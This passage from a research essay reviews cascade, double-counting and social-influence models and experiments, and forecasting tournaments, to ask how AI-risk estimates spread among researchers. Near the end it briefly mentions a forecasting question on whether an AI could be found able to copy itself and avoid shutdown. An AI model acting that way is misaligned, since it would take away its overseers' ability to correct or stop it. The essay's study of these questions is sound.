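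DeGroot's averagers can't meet this condition because their weights add up to one. People who each hear only the person immediately before them can't meet it either. In the example, they would all repeat 2% forever. Eyster and Rabin point out that such people behave just as rational ones would, even though they misunderstand where the number came from. Hearing two people is enough to meet the condition. If everyone takes the last two speakers at full value, the estimates run 2%, 2%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 24%, 72%.

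Suppose everyone treats the ten most recent speakers as providing two independent pieces of evidence in total. Each speaker gets only a fifth of full weight, but the pass-through is two, and the group's distance from its starting point in log-odds doubles about every five people. More generally, Eyster and Rabin (2013) proved in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* that any group whose pass-through stays above one in this way has some chance of becoming completely confident of something false, even if its members greatly overrate their own private evidence.

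The problem persists even when a small group talks regularly. In the 2010 paper, three people take turns speaking indefinitely, and each gets fresh evidence before every turn. They don't recount their own earlier contributions, so the weight on old evidence grows by a factor of about 1.6 per turn instead of doubling. The group may still settle on a falsehood, even though any member could learn the truth by ignoring the other two.

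The mistake is surprisingly hard to avoid altogether. Suppose three people speak at once, each starting from even odds, and all say 60%. Three more people hear them and also say 60%. The first three reports are independent and together justify an estimate of 77%, so each of the second three must have had reassuring evidence that brought them back down to 60%. A seventh person who takes all of this into account should arrive at about 23%. Few people who heard six colleagues say 60% would conclude that the claim was probably false. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) consider it unrealistic to expect people to discount fully for this sort of redundancy.

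Eyster and Rabin use mercury as a historical illustration. It was the leading treatment for syphilis from the sixteenth century to the early twentieth, despite its lethal side effects. They model doctors who can see what their predecessors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. In the model, a good drug cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. Rational doctors would abandon a drug after six failures in a row, even if 2,100 earlier doctors had tried it, because they would know that nearly all of those doctors were copying. Real doctors kept prescribing mercury for centuries. The parallel is only suggestive, since they had few alternatives, and Eyster and Rabin concede that it is still hard to prove that mercury did more harm than good.

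Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, derive a similar threshold from a different model. As in DeGroot's model, people divide their attention among others, but resharing and ranking algorithms also magnify errors as they circulate. People forget or correct part of the error in each round. If resharing enlarges errors by 20% a round, people must remove at least a sixth of them each round to stop them growing. AI systems that retrain on what people write add a second feedback loop, which can worsen the errors. Bos and Bosi measure error as distance from the truth, so the errors that grow could be either false reassurance or false alarm.

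### Exchanging arguments

Two colleagues who both put p(doom) at 1% may still learn a lot from each other's reasons, even though their numbers match. According to persuasive arguments theory, which Mäs and Flache take from social psychology, people base their opinions on the arguments they know. In a group that already leans one way, most of the arguments that come up support that side, so members hear new reasons for what they already thought and become more extreme.

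Imagine four people who each start from odds of 1 to 99. Ten arguments bear on the question, eight for doom and two against, and each changes the odds by a factor of two. Everyone knows both arguments against, and each person also knows a different pair of arguments for. The arguments cancel, so all four say 1%. Then they talk until everyone knows all ten. The odds become

1/99 × 2⁸ ÷ 2² = 64/99

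which is a probability of 39%. All four are now far above the highest starting estimate. Averaging would have left them at 1%, and so would double counting, because nobody's number differed from the starting point.

They may well be right. If the ten arguments are independent and nothing else is relevant, 39% is the correct answer and the original 1% came from ignorance. But if there are six more arguments against doom that nobody in the group has heard, the two sides balance and the correct answer is 1%. If instead the eight arguments for doom are really three in different words, the answer is 2%. People can usually recognise an argument they have heard before more easily than they can trace the source of a number. This gives some protection against double counting, but a cleverly rephrased argument may still be counted twice.

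Seven more arguments for than against raise someone's estimate from 1% to 56%, and fourteen more for than against raise it above 99%. Whether a group could end up with such an imbalance depends on whom its members talk to.

Mäs and Flache studied this with simulated people who can remember only a few arguments at a time. A person's opinion is the balance of the arguments they currently remember, from entirely against to entirely for. Whenever two people meet, one adopts an argument from the other and forgets the argument that has gone unmentioned longest. In one run, a hundred people all started exactly in the middle, with five arguments on each side, and strongly preferred to talk to those who agreed with them. After 30,000 conversations, almost all of them had split into two camps of roughly equal size, one at each extreme.

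Groups split permanently only when people strongly preferred like-minded company. Mäs and Flache repeated the simulation with twenty people, running it 500 times at each of several strengths of preference. With no preference or a weak one, every group ended in agreement, and at the lowest strength that produced any permanent split, only one group in 500 divided. When the preference is weak, people still occasionally talk to opponents, and the counterarguments they hear then spread. The model also ignores the number of arguments, so someone who remembers three arguments for and none against is as extreme as someone who remembers thirty for and none against. It therefore shows how people can come to hear only one side, but not what probability they should then report.

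The two researchers also tested the idea on 96 people in groups of eight. Participants had to choose the best site for a leisure centre anywhere between two towns. Each received three arguments, two favouring one town and one favouring the other. They communicated first with three people who leaned the same way, then with four who leaned the other way. Some could pass on only their opinion, some only an argument, and some both.

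The group became more polarised when participants exchanged arguments with people who leaned the same way, whether or not they also saw opinions, but not when they saw only opinions. Once participants met people from the other side, opinions moved closer together in all three conditions, and faster when they exchanged arguments.

The experiment separates the effect of reasons from the effect of numbers, which is necessary for studying cascades, but it is a favourable test. Everyone with the same leaning had received the same counterargument, so in the first phase only supporting arguments could be new to them. The researchers dropped six of the eighteen sessions because too many participants didn't lean the way their arguments were meant to make them lean. Participants also had no previous opinion about the leisure centre, whereas people who discuss AI risk often have strong opinions about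 it. The experiment doesn't show whether the arguments that circulate among those people are one-sided.

### Contagion

Network researchers often model the spread of an idea on the spread of a disease. *Cognitive cascades* (Rabb, Cowen and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual versions. In simple contagion, each contact with someone who holds a belief gives you a fixed chance of adopting it. If that chance is 10%, ten contacts give you about a 65% chance. In complex contagion, you adopt the belief once a large enough share of the people you know hold it. If your threshold is a third and you have twelve colleagues, you won't adopt the belief until four of them hold it.

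These models suit things that people either do or don't do, such as signing an open letter or using the term "p(doom)", but they suit probabilities badly. Someone at 5% who talks to someone at 90% might move only to 8%, or might decide that the other person is a crank. Rabb and colleagues object that neither version can represent a person whose response to a new belief depends on what they already think. Their alternative puts belief on a seven-point scale, from strong disbelief to strong belief, and makes people much more likely to accept a message close to their current view.

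A very high estimate could spread through a population like that in steps, from people at 50% to people at 20% and then to people at 10%, even if those at 10% would have dismissed 50% outright. But each person adopts a position that someone else already held, so under contagion, as under averaging, no one can end up above the highest initial estimate.

### The models side by side

These processes can work in sequence. A few people might reach 95% by exchanging arguments and then refuse to change their estimates. Their colleagues, who never heard the arguments, would then gradually raise their own estimates by averaging. The table gives the sign you would expect from each process acting alone, and includes the rational cascade for comparison.

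| Model | Assumption about people | Highest reachable estimate | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cascade | They correctly infer evidence from others' yes-or-no statements | Usually not far above the estimate at which people speak out | Modest public counterevidence quickly ends the agreement |
| Averaging | They move to a weighted average of the estimates around them | The highest starting estimate | Estimates draw together, and the highest ones fall unless their holders ignore everyone else |
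| Double counting | They treat repeated evidence as new, with a pass-through above one | Almost 100% | Later speakers are more extreme than earlier ones without having new evidence |
| Exchange of arguments | They collect arguments, mostly from one side | No fixed limit; it depends on the arguments in circulation | People can name the reasons that moved them, and counterarguments bring them back |
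| Contagion | They catch a belief whole from one or more contacts | The highest starting estimate | People jump to a figure that their contacts already held |

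## Controlled experiments on copying, double counting and the retelling of risks

In a laboratory, experimenters can hand out the private evidence, so they know what each participant ought to conclude and can compare it with what the participant says. Nobody can do this for opinions about AI risk. Most participants in the experiments described here were students or internet volunteers, who judged things like urns, coin flips, calories and pop songs. Their answers test what the cascade models assume about people but can't show whether any particular p(doom) came from copying.

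### Following other people's choices

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first laboratory test of the cascade model in 1997, with 72 students in groups of six. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held the reverse. Anderson and Holt picked an urn at random, and the students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each student heard the earlier guesses but saw only their own ball. A correct guess earned two dollars. In the main version, the early guesses leaned far enough one way to make a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and a cascade formed in 41 of them. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

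People do sometimes set aside their own evidence, but perhaps not for the reasons the theory gives. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran a follow-up to test whether students who joined cascades were applying Bayes' rule. They found little sign of it, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. When the evidence favoured following others over one's own signal, people failed to do so in most cases. The average person gave up their own signal only when the odds against it were higher than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

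The true bias is probably smaller than Weizsäcker found, because he estimated the reliability of the private signals from the data, even though the experimenters had set it and told the participants. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. The odds at which people abandoned their own signal to follow others fell to about 1.6 to 1, and they followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time.

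This reluctance would change the worked example of a rational cascade, in which people start at 5% and speak out at 10%. After two people have voiced alarm, a third person with reassuring evidence puts the risk at 10.9%. The odds at 10.9% are only 1.1 times the odds at 10%, which wouldn't be enough to make a typical participant go against their own evidence. The third person would therefore stay quiet, and no cascade would start.

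If the third person is alarmed too, and onlookers understand how people behave, the public belief reaches 40%. A fourth person with reassuring evidence then puts the chance of danger at 22%, where the odds are 2.6 times those at the bar, and joins in. So it now takes three alarmed people in a row to start the cascade, instead of two. If there is no danger, the first three people will all be alarmed only 2.7% of the time, compared with 9% for the first two. Reluctance to follow others therefore makes false alarms rarer, but when a cascade does form, the public belief stops changing at a higher estimate.

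### Counting the same evidence twice

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. Half the participants saw these four numbers. The other half saw A's number and three averages, each of A's number and one other computer's. They knew exactly how the averages were calculated and had to pass a test on this before starting.

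In one round the four computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. Participants who received the averages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original numbers, but if they simply averaged what they saw, they got 9.88, because all four messages included computer A's 12. The median answer was 8 among participants who saw the original numbers and 9.1 among those who saw the averages. In nine of the ten rounds, the two groups' answers differed significantly in the direction that double counting predicts.

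Enke and Zimmermann measure neglect on a scale from 0 (fully allowing for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it). The overlap raised average neglect by 0.38. Someone who answers correctly gives computer A 25% of the weight, and someone who ignores the overlap gives it 62.5%, so 0.38 corresponds to a weight of about 39%. Few people were near this average, because most either handled the overlap correctly or ignored it almost completely.

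Tripling the rewards made people spend longer on the problem but didn't reduce the bias. The bias disappeared when there were only two computers and one average. It came back when participants received extra messages based on the same two computers, although the arithmetic they needed was no harder. Alternating between overlapping and separate information drew attention to the difference and removed much of the bias. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can do the arithmetic but often don't notice that they need to.

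The size of the effect also varied between versions. Median neglect was 0.68 in the basic experiment but 0.24 in a version where people chose when to start after receiving the instructions, according to Enke and Zimmermann's appendix. Each figure comes from fewer than fifty people.

In a more realistic test, participants read newspaper reports of economic forecasts. A German research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own, so the two forecasts overlapped. Participants again seemed to count the institute's opinion twice. Someone who reads a joint statement on AI risk and then an interview with one of its signers faces a similar problem.

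Because these participants were averaging, double counting could distort their estimates but couldn't make them run away.

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, had people add evidence up instead. A computer flipped 100 coins for each participant and reported the numbers of heads and tails. The difference between the two was the participant's own number. Each participant had to enter the sum of that number and the numbers of everyone who had moved in earlier periods, a running total that works like log-odds. They earned more the closer they got, and they could see all the earlier entries but not the coin flips behind them.

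Half of the 168 students moved one at a time. Each needed only to add their own number to the last entry, which should already have included everything before it. About three-quarters of the entries followed this rule. From the third turn on, following it was 14 times as common as adding up all the earlier entries, which is the full neglect in Eyster and Rabin's theoretical model. Participants earned £18.25 on average, slightly more than the £16.99 they would have got by ignoring everyone else. But the few who double counted misled people who came after them. In a simulated game of 48 turns with a similar mix of players, the last player would have done better to ignore the others.

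The other 84 students moved four at a time, which makes the problem much harder. In the third period, each of the four entries from the second period already includes all four from the first, so the correct method is to add up the second period's entries and subtract three times the total from the first. Participants subtracted in this way about 35% of the time in the third period and 10% of the time after that. The table shows how much weight entries put on the first period's coin flips.

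| Period | Correct weight | Measured weight | Weight under full neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 13.5 | 125 |
| 6 | 1 | 19.6 | 625 |

By the last period, participants gave the earliest evidence about a thirtieth of the weight it would have had under full neglect. Their final entries were still far off, averaging more than 600 in size when the right answers were mostly between 10 and 70. Over the whole game, participants earned £14.93 on average but would have earned £18.32 by ignoring one another.

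The coin flips can also stand for weak evidence about a claim. Suppose each coin lands heads 51% of the time if the claim is true and 49% of the time if it is false. Then a surplus of 40 heads over tails multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 5, and a surplus of 600 multiplies them by over 20 billion. Someone who initially gave the claim a 1% chance should end up near 5% in the first case and practically certain in the second.

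The measured weight roughly doubled per period on average, while full neglect would have multiplied it by five. Partial neglect can therefore still produce runaway estimates, though more slowly. In the theory, runaway growth requires a pass-through above one. Eyster and colleagues tried to measure directly how much weight people gave to earlier entries, but the results were too imprecise to show whether the weights added up to more than one. The evidence for runaway growth is therefore the observed growth, which covers a few periods and has wide margins of error.

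In one of these games, a player whose correct answer was −2 entered −2,046. The player had done the arithmetic correctly but assumed that everyone else had too. Careful reasoning about other people's estimates can produce large errors if those people made their estimates without the same care.

Researchers who read the same statements about AI and then publish their own views in the same month are in much the same position as players who move four at a time. They may also find runaway estimates harder to spot than the players did, because a probability of 99.9% just looks like confidence. In one of the single-file games, several players added up all the earlier entries and pushed the total above 1,800. That looked absurd because each person contributes about 10, and other players saw that something was wrong and entered numbers near zero.

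Some evidence points against double counting. *Treasure Hunt*, a field experiment by the economists Markus Mobius, Tuan Phan and Adam Szeidl, studied how information spreads through ordinary conversations. The results best fitted a model in which people remember where information came from and avoid counting it twice. Information also travelled at most two steps from its source and became less reliable on the way. These patterns would prevent most runaway estimates. However, p(doom) figures also spread through articles and lists, which can carry a number much further than conversation does.

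### Seeing other people's numbers

Averaging models predict that people's estimates converge when they see one another's. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Switzerland. The students estimated quantities such as the length of a border or the number of crimes in a year, and answered each question five times. Between answers, some saw the other participants' estimates, some saw only the average, and some saw neither.

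Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. As the range of estimates shrank, the truth was more often near its edge. The students also became more confident as they converged. An outsider might reasonably have taken their agreement and confidence as a sign that they knew the answer.

Influence can also improve a group's estimates. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned 1,360 people to groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, and could then revise their answers twice. In some groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of their contacts' estimates. In others, one person at the centre had far more influence than anyone else. People in the control groups saw nobody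 else's answers.

The average estimate became more accurate in the groups where influence was equal. People whose first answers were more accurate tended to change them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. In the groups with a central person, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

The benefit depended on accurate people being more stubborn. This is plausible when people estimate calories, since someone who cooks a lot probably realizes they know more than most. On AI risk, nobody can check whether the people who refuse to change their estimates are the accurate ones. If the most stubborn person is at 95%, the same process will pull the group towards 95%, as in the averaging example.

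Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four sets of experiments with 4,002 participants to explain the conflicting results. They found that whether influence helps depends on how people's initial estimates are distributed as well as on the structure of the network. Suppose nine people say 5% and one very influential person says 55%, so the average is 10%. If the others move toward her estimate, the average rises, which makes it more accurate if the truth is 30% and less accurate if the truth is 10%. The true level of AI risk is unknown, so nobody can tell from the pattern of influence alone whether a group is getting closer to it.

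### Passing a warning along a chain

In the theory of double counting, people who each hear only from the person before them can't produce a runaway estimate. But a warning can change as it passes from one person to the next, because people choose what to repeat.

In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier studied chains of ten people talking about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is controversial. The first person in each chain read about its benefits and harms and then told the second person about it, the second told the third, and so on.

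The messages became shorter and less accurate as people passed them on. Chains that started with the same information produced different messages. People's impressions of how dangerous triclosan was were preserved better than the facts. Speakers adjusted the message to fit what they already thought, and this influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases grew more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

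People who already think a substance is dangerous pass on information about its harms, while those who think it is safe pass on information about its benefits. On this evidence, a community that starts out worried about AI would become more worried by talking about it, and an unworried one would become more relaxed.

Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills found a more general drift towards bad news. In *Bad News Has Wings* (2018), they gave people balanced information about either nuclear power or food additives. In chains of eight, each person wrote a message for the next. Messages contained more negative statements the further they travelled along the chain, and the increase was greater for nuclear power. Jagiello and Hills chose nuclear power as an example of a "dread risk", one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and deadly. Human extinction through AI fits this description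 at least as well.

Some participants late in the chains also received the original balanced information, but it did little to reduce the bias. By contrast, one piece of good public evidence can end a rational cascade. However, people who knew more about the subject were less affected by dread, so the drift may be weaker among AI researchers than among the public.

Neither experiment asked for a probability of catastrophe. To see how large the effect on one could be, imagine a report with ten arguments for doom and ten against, each of which changes the odds by a factor of two. The first reader starts at 1% and stays there because the arguments cancel. Now suppose that each person who retells the report repeats 90% of the alarming arguments they heard but only 70% of the reassuring ones. After seven retellings, about five alarming arguments and one reassuring argument are left. A listener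 who also starts at 1%, and takes the message at face value, ends up at 14%:

1/99 × 2⁵ ÷ 2 = 16/99

Nobody in the chain started above 1%, lied or exaggerated, so selective retelling can by itself raise estimates above the highest starting point. The number of alarming arguments that survive limits the rise, and listeners can correct for it if they know that bad news is more likely to be passed on. They can also read the original report, though in Jagiello and Hills' experiment that came too late to help much.

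### The same material, different outcomes

titotal's story about mirror bacteria depends on a claim about an alternative history, in which the first thinker said 0.1% instead of 5%. Testing a claim like this requires several groups that start out the same and can't see one another.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts created such groups in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many people in that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with no downloads.

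When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less popular. The most popular songs also differed between worlds. One song ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Listing the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more noticeable, strengthened both effects. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

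Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of false popularity by letting download counts build up and then reversing them, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Many songs kept some of their false success or failure, but the very best ones recovered in the long run. If the same is true of arguments about AI, false early popularity could distort opinion for a long time without permanently hiding the strongest evidence. But an argument about superintelligence is much harder to judge than a song, which people can tell whether they like in three minutes.

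Opinions can also depend on early accidents. In *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019), Michael Macy and colleagues used the same design with Democrats and Republicans in the United States. They chose issues on which the parties had no established position, and showed participants which party's supporters had agreed more with each statement so far. Democrats in one world often favoured positions that Republicans favoured in another, because later participants followed the early movers in their own party.

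This is the closest experimental parallel to a belief cascade about AI, but participants chose sides rather than giving probabilities. It suggests that group loyalty matters as well as information. If one camp becomes known for high estimates and another for low ones, people may pick a figure partly to show which camp they belong to.

Researchers can easily repeat an experiment in many separate populations by simulating them with language models. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told a language model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then asked whether it accepted the claim too. When the claim was plausible, the model was more likely than not to accept it if three expert peers or about nine unreliable ones had done so. Less plausible claims needed more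 support.

They then linked thirty copies of the model in a network and let them influence one another. Highly plausible claims spread to almost all the copies, and very implausible ones spread to few. When a claim was moderately plausible, it sometimes spread through the whole network and sometimes died out under the same conditions. Once the copies reached a consensus, it lasted even after the researchers removed the committed believers who had helped to create it. The results were similar with a second language model, and with claims about commuting times.

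These results show what happens when many agents follow a certain pattern of influence, but not that people follow it. The researchers' instructions had a large effect, since agents described as credulous accepted implausible claims from a single peer, while those described as hardened or skeptical never accepted them at all. The thirty agents were also copies of one small model, so they had far more in common than thirty people would. They could only accept or reject a claim, and they gave each other no reasons.

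Simulations like this are more useful for planning experiments with people. They can suggest, for example, choosing claims of middling plausibility, where chance matters most, and running enough groups to see both outcomes. Researchers still have to study people to learn how strongly they influence one another.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

Participants in the urn experiments had seen only one ball. If people are reluctant to give up even that weak signal, AI researchers with years of experience and a reputation built on a particular view should be even less willing to give up their view. This counts against explanations in which experts drop their own estimates and copy someone else's.

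Professional expertise does not fully protect people from copying others' mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment in which some investors from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices against their own signals. The game used urns, so their knowledge of markets was of little use. AI researchers may be in a similar position when they judge political or military risks outside their field.

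How much people copy others also depends on whether they think a question has a right answer. Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, found that people relied on what others did in a task with an objectively correct solution, but on their own preferences in a subjective one. P(doom) resembles both kinds of task. AI will either cause a catastrophe or not, but no one can check the estimates in time to reward the people who were right. Researchers who see p(doom) as a factual estimate may learn from one another, while those who see it as an expression of their general outlook may hardly respond to other people's figures.

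Double counting seems more likely than simple copying to carry over to the AI debate, because a person can do it without giving up a strongly held view. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiments, participants double counted more when they had more messages to take in, and the AI debate contains thousands of overlapping papers, posts and interviews. Participants with higher scores on school and intelligence tests double counted less, so researchers should be less prone to it. But the participants also knew exactly how the messages overlapped, while researchers usually have to guess which of their colleagues' opinions rest on the same arguments.

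On the other hand, researchers can ask colleagues where an estimate came from and argue about it, while the students in the coin-flipping game saw only numbers. The laboratory results are therefore most relevant to people who see bare figures in a list or headline. Forecasting tournaments, in which experts exchange both numbers and reasons, come closer to the way researchers influence one another.

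## Surveys and forecasting tournaments: do experts converge on each other's figures?

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists (32 of them in AI), tried to change one another's minds about the chances of a global catastrophe. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the estimates are dated, but how the participants responded to one another is still informative.

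### The persuasion tournament of 2022

Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage they could also read other teams' arguments. The organisers offered prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

The organisers could not award prizes for accuracy on dates after 2030, so they used reciprocal scoring for those forecasts. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say. They scored higher the closer their predictions were to the others' actual estimates. Their own estimates did not affect their scores, so they could do well without moving towards the group.

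The tournament counted it as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for extinction caused by AI:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Months of argument barely narrowed this gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views. In their first report on the tournament, in 2023, the organisers described very little convergence within teams, even among the most active participants.

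If people readily copied or averaged the figures around them, this should not have happened. If each side had moved just a fifth of the way towards the other in log-odds, the AI experts' odds for 2100 would have fallen from eight times the superforecasters' to about three and a half times. Full double counting would have moved people much further.

The result would also be odd if everyone had reasoned perfectly. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly keep disagreeing about a probability, even if their private evidence differs. Karger and colleagues think the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they didn't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for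 the long term but not for the short term, which fits this account.

There are also more mundane explanations. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that by the time the two groups met, people had been taking part for months and the organisers no longer required anyone to comment. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The person he had most success in persuading thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. This objection weakened after McCluskey pointed the person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but it took a good deal of attention to persuade someone by argument on this single point.

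Using reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range estimates of it. People can only defer to what they think others believe. Someone at 5% who gives half the weight to her colleagues will go up to 7.5% if she thinks they average 10%, but down to 4% if she knows they average 3%. A group's estimates could therefore rise because its members defer to a consensus that doesn't exist. But the worried participants may equally have started with high estimates and assumed that others shared them, in which case nobody's opinion influenced theirs.

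### Committed forecasters, newcomers and readers

The tournament is much better evidence about people with settled views than about newcomers. In the year before it, 44% of the specialists had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk. The superforecasters usually started from how often similar things had happened, and had a track record to justify doing so. titotal's account of how 5% becomes the moderate position is about people who have no figure of their own and need one, and hardly anyone like that would volunteer for months of unfamiliar forecasting.

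However, Scott Alexander's essay *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that many participants had never really encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction. If so, their refusal to change their estimates is stronger evidence than it looks against the idea that people readily copy each other's figures, since they had the least reason to trust their own view of AI.

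The lack of movement is also compatible with experts having been influenced earlier. An expert who has already taken the published estimates into account shouldn't update again on hearing them from a teammate. Participants received background material that included earlier expert figures where these existed, so even the forecasts they made alone were not fully independent.

Alexander did lower his own estimate of the chance of AI extinction after seeing the tournament's much lower figures. He went from 33% to 20–25%, which was as low as he could honestly make himself go. In log-odds, this is between a seventh and a quarter of the way to the AI experts' 3%. He found it hard to defer to the participants after reading some of their arguments. He also considered the side effects of deferring, and described a compromise in which people act on the experts' view but keep their own estimate, so that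 others don't "double-update" on it and set off cascades. His 20–25% already partly reflects the tournament's figures, so anyone who now defers to it is partly deferring to the tournament.

### Did accuracy favour either side?

In the calorie experiments by Becker and colleagues, influence helped because the more accurate people were more stubborn. The tournament partly tests whether the same holds for AI risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and superforecasters and experts in the relevant field did almost equally well on them.

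Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and domain experts had given 24.6%. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%. The experts were less wrong about AI, but the correlations between participants' overall forecasting accuracy and their estimates of long-run danger were all close to zero.

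So a participant who wanted to defer to the better forecasters would not have known whether to raise or lower their own estimate. The test is weak, because the questions covered only two or three years, and the typical individual did worse than two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues".

The superforecasters' doubts about how fast AI would advance explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI able to replace human labour across the economy, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied then raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

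### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, argued on an online forum and talked one to one on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

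The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports two groups' forecasts of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the course of the collaboration, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

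The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, the concerned group's median moved about 5% of the way towards the sceptics', and the sceptics' median moved 3% of the way towards the concerned group's. Even this overstates how much the two sides influenced each other. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants why their estimates had changed. Six concerned participants had lowered theirs, and three of them credited governments and the public for taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the debate, about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

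One of these participants had started with a very high estimate, 60%, and halved it to 30%, partly because of a change in public opinion that had just culminated in a statement signed by many leading figures in AI. This participant thought that prominent people's alarm made a slowdown more likely. Someone who knew little about AI might have read the same statement, deferred to the signatories and become more worried. Public alarm can therefore raise or lower estimates, depending on whether people treat it as evidence of danger or as part of the response to it.

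By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments in roughly the other's own terms, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate well. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. They thought that killing literally everyone is hard, and that many things would have to go wrong at once for humanity to die out. The concerned participants started from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, and they thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

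Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Expressed as odds, the groups' final medians for 2100 differ by a factor of about 200, and their thousand-year medians by a factor of about 1.6.

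Eight weeks is also a short time. If the gap kept shrinking by 8% every eight weeks, it would halve in about fifteen months and fall to a fifth of its original size in three years. There is no reason to expect such a steady rate, but the experiment can't rule out the slow influence that colleagues might have on one another over a career. The sceptics were also not typical, because the organisers had picked people who still put the risk below 1% after months of discussing the arguments in the earlier tournament.

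### Would people follow their own side?

In both studies, participants encountered people who disagreed with them. The cascade explanation is mostly about influence among friends, and the collaboration produced a different kind of evidence about that.

The organisers asked which events before 2030 would change participants' minds about 2100. Such events seemed to matter surprisingly little. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. This fits poorly with a rational cascade, in which modest public evidence should be enough to break up the agreement.

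For both groups, however, the question of whether their own peers would change their minds was highly informative, because people who had barely moved towards their opponents expected to move if their peers did.

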